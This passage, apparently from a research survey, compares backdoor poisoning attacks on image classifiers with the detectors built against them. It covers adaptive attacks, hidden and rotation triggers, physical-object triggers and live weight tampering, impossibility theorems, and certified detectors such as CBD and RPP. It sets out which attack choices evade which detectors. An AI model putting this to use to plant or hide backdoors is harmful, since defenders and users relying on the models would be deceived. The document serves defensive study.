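| Clean-label | 93.6% | 0.40 | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Separate trigger for each image, from a generator | 97.5% | 0.44 | 30.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Separate trigger for each image, invisible noise | 95.3% | 0.39 | 0% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 89.0% | 0.26 | 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
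| Adaptive attack, blended | 76.5% | 0.11 | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive attack, patches | 97.5% | 0.09 | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

Activation Clustering and SCAn also found none of the poison in the ordinary blended attack, so their zeros against the adaptive version are weak evidence that it evades detection. Poison made up only about 3% of the target class, and both methods work poorly when the share is that small. SPECTRE's fall from 96.4% to 6.9% is much better evidence that the adaptive attack itself lowers detection. For the patches, Qi and colleagues ran a control with the same triggers but no cover samples. In that control, SCAn found 92.0% of the poison and SPECTRE found 94.7%.

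SPECTRE probably found no poisoned images because it chose the wrong class. It removes 225 images from the one class it ranks as most suspicious. Choosing that many at random from the right class would have removed six or seven poisoned images per run, but SPECTRE removed none in three runs. The poison might still have stood out slightly within its own class, but SPECTRE would have removed nothing from that class.

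### Why the separation disappears

Qi and colleagues gave two explanations for latent separability: the trigger's signal is very strong, and the network learns the backdoor as a separate shortcut. Their tests of the blended attack with parts left out provide evidence about both explanations.

SPECTRE still removed 67.3% of the poison when the attack used weaker, varied training triggers but no cover samples. It removed 28.0% when the attack used cover samples with the ordinary trigger, and that attack succeeded only 52.1% of the time. Weakening the trigger is therefore not enough to hide the poison, which fits the idea of a separate shortcut. But cover samples also keep the network from learning an overwhelming trigger signal, so the experiment can't fully distinguish between the two explanations.

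When an attack with an ordinary blended trigger used only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them. Even the adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images, presumably because the trigger appears so often in training that the network learns a strong signal for it despite the cover samples.

When Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the true clean and poisoned labels, it still found a direction along which the two groups differed, though much less than in ordinary attacks. Defenders don't have those labels, so the adaptive attacks defeat methods that try to separate the groups without them, even though some information about the poison remains in the representations. Qi and colleagues note that attackers who control the training process have made the groups completely inseparable, but leave open whether poisoned data alone can do so.

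### What the attacker gives up

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive patch attack lost little effectiveness. Other datasets were less favourable to the attacker.

| Dataset | Ordinary blend | Adaptive blend | Ordinary patch | Adaptive patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 76.5% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| GTSRB | 86.4% | 82.2% | 99.5% | 63.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 93.1% | 60.8% | 98.3% | 85.7% |

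Some detectors also did better on GTSRB. Spectral Signatures removed 74.4% of the poison from the adaptive patch attack but also discarded about a quarter of the clean data, while SCAn removed 35.6% of the poison. On CIFAR-10, changing the network from the original ResNet-20 to VGG-16 increased the share of poison that Spectral Signatures removed from at most 13.3% to more than half in both adaptive attacks. SPECTRE, however, detected no poison in either attack on VGG-16.

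The number of cover samples controls the trade-off between stealth and success. In the blended attack with 150 poisoned images, 50 cover samples gave a success rate of 86.5%, and SPECTRE removed 45.3% of the poisoned images. With 200 cover samples, the success rate was 74.1% and SPECTRE removed none. Increasing the number to 450 only lowered the success rate further, to 56.5%.

STRIP tests for trigger dominance rather than class separability. Qi and colleagues used it to check incoming images, with a false positive rate of 10%. It caught 99.9% of triggered inputs in the adaptive patch attack. The poison was well hidden in the training set, but the full-strength trigger still overrode other images during use. STRIP caught only 7.4% of triggered inputs in the adaptive blended attack, but it also missed most of them in the ordinary version, catching 14.3%.

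An attacker can use a weaker trigger to avoid detection by STRIP. The next table shows four versions of the patch trigger, tested on the same kind of backdoor. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible shares of triggered inputs that both fool the network and escape STRIP, assuming both rates are measured over all triggered inputs.

| Trigger used in the attack | Attack success | Caught by STRIP | Succeeds and escapes |
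|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 97.5% | 99.0% | 0–1% |
| Weaker | 86.5% | 70.0% | 16.5–30% |
| Weaker still | 59.7% | 35.0% | 24.7–59.7% |
| Weakest | 25.6% | 5.3% | 20.3–25.6% |

The strongest trigger is the attacker's worst choice against a defender who runs STRIP. The attacker does much better by accepting a lower success rate in order to evade detection, and this reduction doesn't protect the defender. Even these detection rates require a false positive rate of 10%.

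### Poison that doesn't contain the trigger

A defender who inspects the adaptive poison by eye could still find triggers and false labels. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) removed both clues in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*. Their poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class and have the correct label, but small pixel changes make the network represent them much as it represents source-class images with the trigger. The trigger itself appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor.

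One evaluation of Spectral Signatures used ten pairs of ImageNet classes. In each test, the target class had 800 clean and 100 poisoned images, and the defender knew which class to inspect. The method removed the 135 images with the highest scores. For eight pairs, none of the removed images was poisoned. For the other two, the method removed 55 and 8 poisoned images.

In eight of ten tests, Spectral Signatures removed 135 of 900 images without catching a single poisoned one. Saha and colleagues attribute this to the lack of separation between poisoned and clean images. But if the two groups had been indistinguishable, removing that many images would have caught about 15 poisoned ones per test. Finding none so often means that the poisoned images scored lower than most clean ones, so they must have been unusually close to the class mean along the direction that Spectral Signatures checks.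 The groups did differ, but in the opposite way from the one the method relies on, and a defender has no obvious reason to remove the most typical images in a class.

The test also left out the training that Tran and colleagues expected to create the signal by amplifying the trigger in the representations. Saha and colleagues changed only the last layer of a pretrained network, so the poison couldn't affect the representations. Their attack made the network misclassify about 56% of triggered source images on average. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tried the attack on networks trained from scratch, and it succeeded only 3.5% to 5.0% of the time.

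Souri and colleagues designed a hidden-trigger attack that works on networks trained from scratch. They altered 500 CIFAR-10 images from the target class and measured how often the backdoor still worked after each defence.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| Spectral Signatures | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| Activation Clustering | 15.2% | 72.4% |
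| STRIP | 62.7% | 92.2% |

Spectral Signatures helps, but far less than it did for Tran and colleagues, who used the same number of poisoned images with visible triggers and almost eliminated the attack. Activation Clustering stops the attack better, but a 20-point loss of accuracy suggests that it removed a lot of clean data. Some of the drop in attack success may come from training on less data. Removing the same number of images at random would have tested this.

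The 85.3% success rate also requires the attacker to prepare the poison on the same type of network as the victim's. When the attacker didn't know the type, average success fell to between about 30% and 58%, depending on which networks the attacker used for preparation. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images altered, it was 44% at best.

### A different trigger for every image

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) argued that existing defences worked mainly because every poisoned image carried the same trigger. The paper's attack adds faint noise that differs from image to image. With 10% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded 99.5% of the time on 200 ImageNet classes and 100% on a face dataset.

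The paper's plots show higher STRIP scores for this attack than for an ordinary patch or a blended pattern, so STRIP is less likely to flag it. SentiNet's heat maps also failed to pick out the trigger. They might have failed even if every image had carried the same noise, because the noise covers the whole image and SentiNet assumes the trigger is small.

STRIP tests one input at a time and needs the trigger to keep working when a second image is superimposed on it. It never moves a trigger from one image to another, so Li and colleagues aren't quite right when they also say that it needs a fixed trigger. Noise may stop working as a trigger under the second image if it is faint, or if the network recognises it only together with the image it came from.

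Two of their other tests suggest that the trigger is still dominant. In the first, images of random noise, with triggers made for them, were classified as the target class at least 99.9% of the time, so the trigger doesn't need any particular content around it. In the second, each image was given a trigger made for a different image. The attack success rate dropped to 23.3% on ImageNet but was still 98.1% on faces, so almost any of the face triggers worked on any face, even though the triggers were all different.

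Changing the trigger for each image is much less effective against detectors that examine representations. In Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, SPECTRE found all the poisoned samples from this attack and SCAn found 91.8%. Spectral Signatures found only 63.5%, but that was enough to reduce attack success from 95.3% to 1.1% after retraining.

### More than one target label

Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, criticised STRIP for assuming that every triggered input goes to the same class. They tested STRIP on nine backdoored networks, with the threshold set for a 3% false positive rate. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that STRIP missed in seven of these tests.

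| Dataset and trigger | Target | Missed by STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, patterned trigger | Each digit goes to the next one | 99.2% |
| Traffic signs, Post-it note | One class | 100% |
| Traffic signs, photo filter | One class | 99.95% |
| Faces, sunglasses | One class | 10.3% |
| Faces, lipstick | One class | 18.4% |
| Faces; lipstick, coloured eyebrows or sunglasses | One class for all three triggers | 11.8%, 63.7%, 5.8% |
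| Faces; lipstick, coloured eyebrows or sunglasses | A separate class for each trigger | 15.9%, 53.6%, 15.6% |

The digit result fits their prediction, but the rest of the table suggests another cause. STRIP missed every input with a Post-it note, although that attack had only one target. The last two rows are the best comparison because they use the same three triggers. STRIP missed an average of 27% of inputs when the triggers shared a target and 28% when each had its own, so the number of targets made almost no difference.

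The digit attack is different because the network must recognise the digit before adding one to it. When STRIP blends in a second digit, the trigger could apply to either digit, so the prediction becomes uncertain. Source-specific attacks cause the same problem. STRIP fails when the output depends on both the trigger and the rest of the image, however many target classes there are.

The Post-it result is harder to explain, since Gao and colleagues missed nothing on the same traffic-sign dataset. The Post-it's position varied between images, which may have affected the result. Ordinary training settings such as the learning rate could also matter, since Veldanda and Garg found that they changed another defence's results, but they didn't investigate this case.

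An attacker may also want to choose the target class at the moment of the attack. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) trained a generator that makes a suitable trigger for any image and any target class. With 10% of the samples poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on four datasets and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most one percentage point. An attack that gave each class its own patch succeeded only 48.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% of the time on a dataset with 200 classes.

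In Doan and colleagues' plots, the scores of clean and triggered images overlap under both STRIP and Spectral Signatures. The test doesn't isolate the effect of having many targets, because the attacker also controls training and makes a different trigger for each image, and either could explain the overlap. Doan and colleagues showed that the same generator can plant a working backdoor in a network the attacker didn't train, but they didn't run the detectors on those networks.

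### A rotated sign instead of a sticker

An attacker may not need to add anything to the image. *Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the angle of the object as the trigger. A network with this backdoor recognises an upright stop sign but classifies it as a speed limit sign when it is tilted. When the researchers photographed a real stop sign outdoors, turned to the chosen angle, the most effective versions of the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time.

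They ran three of the detectors on backdoors that work on many classes. STRIP flagged 10% of clean images.

| Dataset and angle | STRIP | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 45° | 9.7% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| Traffic signs, 90° | 10.5% | 74.7% | 59.5% |
| Faces, 45° | 2.0% | 4.0% | 76.0% |
| Faces, 90° | 0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

When the trigger was a rotation, STRIP did no better than guessing on traffic signs and worse than guessing on faces. Wu and colleagues suggest that blending the rotated image with an upright one destroys the features the network uses to recognise the rotation.

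The other two detectors often found the poison, but not reliably. In one set of five runs that differed only in their random starting point, Activation Clustering found more than 98% of the poison in four runs and none in the other. Spectral Signatures found nothing in three of its five runs on faces rotated by 90°. A defender usually trains the network once and can't tell whether the detector failed on that run. Activation Clustering also removed almost 40% of the clean traffic signs, which makes its detection rates on that data less impressive.

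Wu and colleagues didn't test SentiNet, but its premise fails here because a tilted sign contains no small region that SentiNet could cut out and paste elsewhere. If it cut out the whole sign, any change in the predictions would probably register in its noise test as an effect of the region's size.

A defender who suspects a rotation trigger can rotate the training images at random. Rotations of up to 45° in either direction reduced the success of a 45° trigger on traffic signs from 80.7% to 0.8%. They did little against a 90° trigger, which still worked 73.6% of the time. Training on every angle stops all of these triggers, but a traffic-sign network then has trouble with signs whose meaning depends on direction, such as left and right turns.

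### Real objects as triggers

Most experiments add the trigger to images digitally. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing everyday objects, including sunglasses, stickers and a bandana. With 25% of the training data poisoned, six of the seven objects gave attack success rates of at least 98% on a VGG16 network, but earrings worked only 69% of the time. Objects that weren't on the face had little effect on the network's output, which limits the objects an attacker can use.

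All the detectors performed poorly on the six successful triggers. Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean images and missed 35% to 76% of poisoned ones. Spectral Signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisoned images. STRIP caught between 11% and 41% of triggered inputs, depending on the object, at a false positive rate of 5%.

Wenger and colleagues attribute the failure of Activation Clustering to the triggers, such as sunglasses and tattoos, which are real objects that may resemble features of clean photographs. Consistent with this, the activations of clean and triggered images were correlated, with coefficients from 0.33 to 0.86.

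The amount of poison is another possible explanation. There were 535 clean photographs of the ten volunteers, and 80% of them, or about 43 per person, were used for training. To make up 25% of the training data, the attacker had to add about 143 poisoned images, all labelled as the same person. About three quarters of that person's training images were therefore poisoned. Activation Clustering treats the smaller group as suspect, so even if it had separated the two groups perfectly, it could have flagged the clean photographs and kept the poisoned ones. The guarantee for Spectral Signatures also doesn't apply when most of a class is poisoned. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether physical triggers reduce latent separability.

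STRIP's result is more informative because STRIP doesn't use the training data, so the share of poison can't affect it in this way. Wenger and colleagues argue that real objects become hard to see when STRIP blends two photographs, whereas bright digital patterns stay visible. STRIP has the same weakness with faint and image-wide triggers. This weakness matters in practice because a sticker on a stop sign is also a physical object, photographed in changing light and from different distances.

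### An attacker who changes the model after training

Offline detectors assume that the model in use is the one the defender inspected. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020), the attacker breaks into the computer that runs the model and overwrites some of its weights in memory. The defender's training set contains no poison for Activation Clustering or Spectral Signatures to find, and a scan of the original model would also find nothing.

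An online detector could still catch triggered inputs. But STRIP relies on the model's confidence, measured by the entropy of its predictions on blended images, and Costales and colleagues developed a way to bypass STRIP by manipulating that entropy. Gao and colleagues had tried a crude version of this attack on STRIP, their own detector, and could recognise it because clean images had unusual scores. Costales and colleagues expect SentiNet to be vulnerable to similar manipulation, because its heat maps depend on the model's weights.

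This attacker needs far more access than someone who contributes training images, often including administrator rights. An attacker with that access could perhaps switch off the detector or change its threshold, unless the detector runs on a separate machine. For most defenders, the more relevant threat is a supplier who controls training from the start and can manipulate confidence in the same way without breaking into any system.

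### Do the failures persist?

The older detectors STRIP and SCAn still missed many attacks in the 2025 and 2026 tests by Kou and colleagues and in *NCCR* and *SCR*.

Newer detectors catch some of what the earlier ones miss. TED-LaST catches most triggered inputs in Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks, so making poisoned and clean samples look alike in one layer evidently doesn't hide the path a triggered image takes to that layer. But TED-LaST checks inputs while the model is in use, so it doesn't help a defender who wants to clean a training set. Class subspace orthogonalization helps much more against patch triggers than against a trigger that warps the image.

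## Whether backdoors can be detected without assumptions

Each detector discussed so far relies on some side effect of the attack, and for almost every side effect, somebody has built an attack that avoids it. Researchers have argued in two lines of theoretical work that any detector must rely on some such assumption about the attack, although they prove less than their conclusions suggest.

### One dataset with two possible histories

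Suppose a city puts the same yellow inspection sticker on all its speed-limit signs, and 500 photographs in a training set come from that city. Every label is correct. A network trained on this data may learn that the sticker indicates a speed limit, and then misread a stop sign that carries one. Now suppose instead that an attacker pasted the sticker onto 500 ordinary photographs of speed-limit signs. If the pasting is good enough, the two training sets are identical. A detector that receives only the training set must give the same answer for both, so it either misses the attack or wrongly flags the city's photographs.

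Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* using ImageNet photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the network's prediction towards "cat". They also point out that an attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to another photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network predict "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers can similarly make CIFAR-10 networks predict "deer". The antlers are the better example, because a network that predicts "tennis ball" for a photograph containing one isn't obviously wrong.

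Detecting a backdoor requires an assumption even when the poisoned examples have false labels. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit looks wrong only to someone who already knows what stop signs look like. Statistical methods that treat poison as outliers need similar knowledge. They usually assume that clean data follow some known distribution, but nobody has such a description for photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector must assume something about the clean data or the attack.

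### The trigger as the strongest feature

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "has cat ears" or "has a yellow sticker". To define its strength, imagine training many networks on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average margin on images that have the feature but were not in the subset, when the subset contains exactly k images with the feature. (The margin is the score of an image's given label minus the highest other score.) The strength at k is

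s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the average margin is 2.00 with 100 stickered images in the subset and 2.03 with 101, the sticker's strength at 100 is 0.03. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more photograph of it helps a network recognise the breed a lot, while one more photograph with grass in it changes very little.

The argument for the assumption is that a successful backdoor must raise g from low with no poison to high with all of it, so g must rise steeply somewhere. Also, if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, and a defender would have no reason to remove the trigger first.

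The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the detector estimates the influence of every training image on every other. It does this with datamodels, which are linear formulas that predict the margin on image z from the list of images in the training subset. The weight w(z, i) is roughly how much including image i raises the margin on z. The strength of a feature is then approximately

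average over images z with the feature of [mean w(z, i) for i with the feature − mean w(z, i) for i without it]

Poisoned images should therefore form a group whose members help each other much more than the rest of the data helps them. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best-scoring group consists of exactly the poisoned images if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin, the linear formulas are accurate enough and the defender knows the number of poisoned images. The exact search takes too long in practice, so they start from random groups of ten different sizes, swap images in and out until no swap improves the score, and remove the images that most often end up in the final groups.

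The table shows four of their eight tests on CIFAR-10. The figures are the network's accuracy on triggered images after each defence, so a high number means the backdoor has stopped working. Inverse Self-Paced Learning is a 2021 defence that assumes poisoned images don't help a network classify clean ones.

| Poison (share of training set) | No defence | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Strongest feature |
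|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels (1.5%) | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| False labels (5%) | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Correct labels, images altered to be harder to recognise (5%) | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, trigger only (10%) | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The strongest-feature detector was the only one that worked in all eight tests. Inverse Self-Paced Learning did slightly better in six of them, but it assumes that training on poisoned images doesn't help a model classify clean ones, which is false when the poisoned images have correct labels and recognisable content. The strongest-feature detector lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, probably in part because it discards at least 10% of the training set.

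It also takes a very large amount of compute. Each test required training 100,000 networks, which took about a day on 16 GPUs even though each small network trained in 40 seconds.

### A strong feature need not dominate

In the test with 5% poison in the table's second row, the assumption failed at first. The random subsets contained half of the data, including about 1,250 poisoned images, which was enough for the network to learn the trigger fully. One more poisoned image therefore made no difference, and the trigger's strength was about zero. Estimated strength barely distinguished poisoned from clean images (AUROC 60.9%). With subsets of 30%, the AUROC rose to 99.3%. The argument that g must rise steeply somewhere doesn't guarantee that it rises at the point where the detector measures it. Khaddaj and colleagues could see the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a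 defender without that knowledge would have to try several subset sizes.

This test also shows that a trigger can be almost completely dominant when its measured strength is close to zero. The network's accuracy on triggered images was 12.9%. If the trigger had overridden every image, accuracy would have been about 10%, since only images that really belonged to the target class would count as correct. Strength and dominance can differ because strength depends on what another training example adds across the dataset, while dominance depends on what the trigger does to a single input.

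A backdoor can also be strong without being dominant. If a sticker works only on stop signs, "stop sign with a sticker" still counts as a feature, and each poisoned stop sign helps the network learn the others. Khaddaj and colleagues' detector might therefore catch source-specific attacks that STRIP and SentiNet miss, but they didn't test any. Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks would be harder to detect, because their random cover samples include images with the same sign and sticker but the correct label.

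### Detection as a hypothesis test

The argument about identical datasets depends on the defender not knowing what clean data should look like. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, study the case where the defender has this knowledge.

In their setting, a coin toss decides how the training set is generated. Either all N samples, each an image with its label, come from a clean distribution P₀, or each sample has a probability γ of coming from a backdoor distribution P_b instead. The detector has to determine which case occurred, and guessing gives an error rate of 50%. A universal detector must keep its error rate below some limit for every permitted pair of P₀ and P_b.

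Detection is impossible if P_b equals P₀, so Pichler and colleagues require the two to be very different, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The main theorem covers detectors given increasing amounts of information.

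| What the detector receives | Universal detection when the number of possible samples is unlimited |
|---|---|
| Trained model and some clean samples | Impossible |
| Training set and some clean samples | Impossible |
| Training set and the exact clean distribution | Impossible |
| Training set and both exact distributions | Possible with enough training samples |

"Impossible" means that no detector can guarantee an error rate below 50% for any nonzero β, however small. If β is zero, a detector given P₀ can raise an alarm when it receives a sample that clean data could never contain.

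The proof uses a clean distribution in which K possible samples are equally likely. The attacker secretly picks a random list containing a share β of them and draws all the poison from that list. The two distributions barely overlap, because the list is short compared with K. But each poisoned sample could also be a clean one, and the only clue is that samples from the list repeat sooner. With N training samples, repeats are rare until N² is comparable to the length of the list, for the same reason that a small group of people rarely includes two with the same birthday. If N = 50,000, K = 10¹⁵ and β = 0.001, the list has 10¹² entries. The theorem's bound is then ½exp(−N²/10¹²), so no detector can guarantee an error rate below 49.9%.

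Pichler and colleagues apply the bound to real datasets by counting every possible grid of pixels. For an error rate of 10% and β = 0.001, a universal detector for CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images. The grids they count include meaningless static, and only a tiny fraction are photographs. But the argument works for any clean distribution with many more than N²/β equally likely samples, and N²/β is only 2.5 × 10¹² for a training set the size of CIFAR-10. There are probably more possible photographs of traffic signs than that, so excluding static would lower the number of training images required but probably not make universal detection possible.

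A more serious limitation is that the proof doesn't require the backdoor to work. The poisoned data in the proof consists of ordinary images with ordinary labels and no common trigger. A network trained on it might behave normally, in which case a defender wouldn't need to detect the attack.

The paper includes a working backdoor in a toy problem with two classes of points in a plane. The detector checks how the points are distributed along one direction. An attacker who knows that direction can shift some points and flip their labels without changing this distribution. With about half of 150 samples poisoned, the detector flagged nothing unusual, although the boundary between the classes had moved. But the paper's numbers imply that the poisoned points are about seven standard deviations from the clean ones in the perpendicular direction (after multiplying each point by its label, as the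 detector does). A detector that checked both directions would find them easily. Spectral Signatures can also fail by checking the wrong direction.

The hats produce a working backdoor, but someone who knew exactly how often clean photographs show cats in hats could notice the excess. Even someone with exact knowledge of the clean data could not detect the secret list, but the list need not produce a backdoor. So neither paper proves that a single attack can both produce a working backdoor and evade every detector.

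### When the theory allows detection

Pichler and colleagues prove that detection is possible when there are few possible samples. The detector counts how often each one occurs and compares the frequencies with the clean distribution. An error rate of α is achievable if

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²)

where |X| is the number of possible samples. With ten possible samples, 10% poison, almost no overlap and a target error rate of 10%, this requires about 26,500 training samples. With 100 possible samples it requires about 3.8 million. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but it clearly won't help with images.

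Another option is to restrict which distributions may occur. A detector with a training set and some clean samples has to decide whether both came from the same distribution, which is a form of out-of-distribution detection. This problem is learnable if a single method, given enough clean samples, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for every permitted pair of distributions. Pichler and colleagues prove that it is learnable exactly when a backdoor detector that has enough clean samples but doesn't know the attack can do almost as well as one that knows both distributions.

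However, the theorem treats a whole training set as one example, and the construction in its proof uses blocks of clean data, each as large as the training set. A defender with several such blocks could train on them instead. The result also doesn't cover a defender who has only the finished model.

### CBD: a guarantee for small, robust triggers

Certified detectors don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because they guarantee detection of only some attacks. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), the first certified detector for backdoored models, inspects a trained model using a small set of clean data. It assumes that the attacker may fully control training but uses only one trigger and one target class.

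1. Take one clean image from each class and add random Gaussian noise to it many times (1,024 in the experiments).
2. Record the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to each class, and average these shares over the images.
3. Take the largest average share as the model's score.

With four classes and a clean model whose predictions never change under the noise, each class has an average share of 25%. If a backdoor makes the model assign 40% of the noisy copies from the other three classes to the target class, the target's share rises to 55%. This happens when the trigger is so small that adding random noise to a clean image often activates the backdoor.

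To set the alarm threshold, Xiang and colleagues train up to 100 "shadow" models on the clean set, with the same architecture as the inspected model, and calculate their scores. The detector is guaranteed to raise an alarm if

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Here Δ is the size of the trigger (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), σ is the noise level, s is the threshold and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The trigger's robustness, π, is the share of an image's noisy triggered copies that the model assigns to the target class, measured on the image where this share is lowest. With σ = 1 and s = 0.4, the guarantee covers triggers up to a size of about 1.5 if π is 0.9 and up to 0.5 if π is 0.6. It covers no triggers if π is below 0.4.

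Because π is the lowest value over images from every class, the guarantee requires a trigger that works on all of them. It therefore depends on both trigger dominance and robustness to noise. It doesn't cover a sticker that works only on stop signs, or an attack that slightly warps each image, which CBD doesn't detect. Xiang and colleagues note that the warping attack is fragile, and that adding noise to each input and taking a majority vote removes much of its effect.

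In the main test, the triggers were random patterns with a size of at most 0.75. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading such a trigger evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 3.5 brightness levels out of 255. Changing a square of nine pixels from black to white has a size of 5.2. With the most aggressive setting, the guarantee covered 98% of the attacks on GTSRB, and the detector caught 100%. The corresponding figures were 98% and 98% on CIFAR-10, 84% and 100% on a dataset of house numbers, and 40% and 72% on TinyImageNet. When the trigger was a visible square on GTSRB, the detector caught 90% of the attacks, but the guarantee covered only 15%.

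The bound on the false positive rate is weaker than these results suggest. It assumes that the shadow models, which have less training data, tend to score at least as high as real clean models. The most aggressive setting also discards the highest 20% of shadow scores, which raises the bound to nearly 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24%. Observed rates in the main test ranged from 0% to 10%, but in another test CBD flagged five of 20 clean CIFAR-10 models.

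A defender can't check the condition directly, because both Δ and π depend on the unknown trigger. But if CBD raises no alarm, the defender can conclude that the model has no single-target backdoor small and robust enough to meet the condition.

### RPP: a guarantee that its proof doesn't support

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a preliminary network on the suspect data, add noise to each training image three times and score the image by the average of the largest change in any class's probability. They expect predictions for poisoned images to change little, so they flag images that score below about the 5th percentile of 100 clean ones.

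This method requires less from the trigger than STRIP does. The trigger has to work when noise is added, but it doesn't have to override a second photograph, and the stop sign under the sticker remains in the image. It could therefore work on source-specific backdoors too, though its ten test attacks don't include TaCT.

The paper's theorem promises detection when the trigger's size is at least

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

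where p is the target class's probability on the triggered image and q is an upper bound on its probability for noisy copies without the trigger. Formally, ζ is an upper bound on the triggered image's score, but the paper replaces it with the detection threshold.

The printed proof doesn't establish this. It derives a lower limit on a poisoned image's score, and this limit falls as the trigger grows. This shows that a poisoned image with a low score must have a large trigger, but not the converse. For example, σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.1 and q = 0.05 give R ≈ 2.9, so a trigger of size 5 meets the condition. If noise disrupts this trigger and the target's probability drops to 0.30, the score is at least 0.69 and the detector misses the image. The theorem is missing the assumption that the trigger survives noise, which CBD includes through π.

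Lin and colleagues also state that the false positive rate is at most α + 1/(n + 1), or 6% with α = 0.05 and n = 100 clean images. This limit doesn't depend on the attack, but the n clean images must come from the same distribution as the clean images being inspected. When the researchers drew both sets from one held-out pool, the false positive rates stayed within the limit. In their main tests, the rates reached 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on TinyImageNet.

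Unequal class sizes explain some of the excess. When the 100 clean images had the same class proportions as the training set, the highest rate in a similar test was 13.7%. Another likely reason is that the preliminary network has trained on the images it inspects but not on the held-out ones, so its predictions may be more stable on the images it has seen.

RPP still performs well in experiments. On CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes, it caught between 89.0% and 98.8% of the poison in ten attacks, with false positive rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. The ten include both adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues, but the versions used were evidently much easier to detect than the originals, since Activation Clustering also caught about 90% of their poison after finding none in Qi and colleagues' own tests. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the others, RPP's detection rates fell to between 41.5%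 and 83.3%.

### What a clean set or knowledge of the data's origin adds

The impossibility theorem applies even to a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly, so no amount of clean data makes universal detection possible. Representative clean data can still help limit false alarms without any assumption about the attacker, but catching attacks requires such an assumption.

Knowing how the data were collected can help a defender, but the theorems don't consider this. Pichler and colleagues treat training samples as independent draws with no record of who supplied them. In the yellow-sticker example, the two training sets are identical, but a defender could ask the city whether it uses such stickers, or notice that all 500 images came from one new contributor. An attacker can forge records too, but then has to deceive the defender about more than the images.

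A defender who has a reliable limit on the number of poisoned images can protect a model without detecting them. The defender splits the data into separate parts, trains a network on each and takes a vote, so that a few poisoned images can change only a few votes. Lin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and nine false labels. The method could guarantee correct predictions for only 56.2% of images. Nine is also far fewer than the 250 poisoned images in Tran and colleagues' smaller attacks.

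A defender who has found a suspicious feature may not need to know whether an attacker put it there. If a yellow sticker makes the network misread stop signs, the network is unsafe either way. The defender can retrain it on correctly labeled images of every kind of sign with the sticker added. Tang and colleagues' results with only 39 cover samples suggest that this could work with few images.

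## How far the published results carry: test conditions, code and language models

*SoK*, the 2025 review of backdoor defences, shows that most published detection rates come from tests on small photographs and a handful of well-known attacks. It covers 181 papers from nine leading security and machine-learning conferences between 2018 and 2025. It also includes two papers from elsewhere, one of them the STRIP paper, because researchers so often use their methods as baselines.

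According to *SoK*, over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported running time. The newest of the five most common test attacks dates from 2021. Many papers reported the attack success rate without the accuracy on clean images, so readers can't tell how much the defence reduces that accuracy. Threat models also differ, since some defences need extra models or clean training data.

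### Spectral Signatures and STRIP on common test benches

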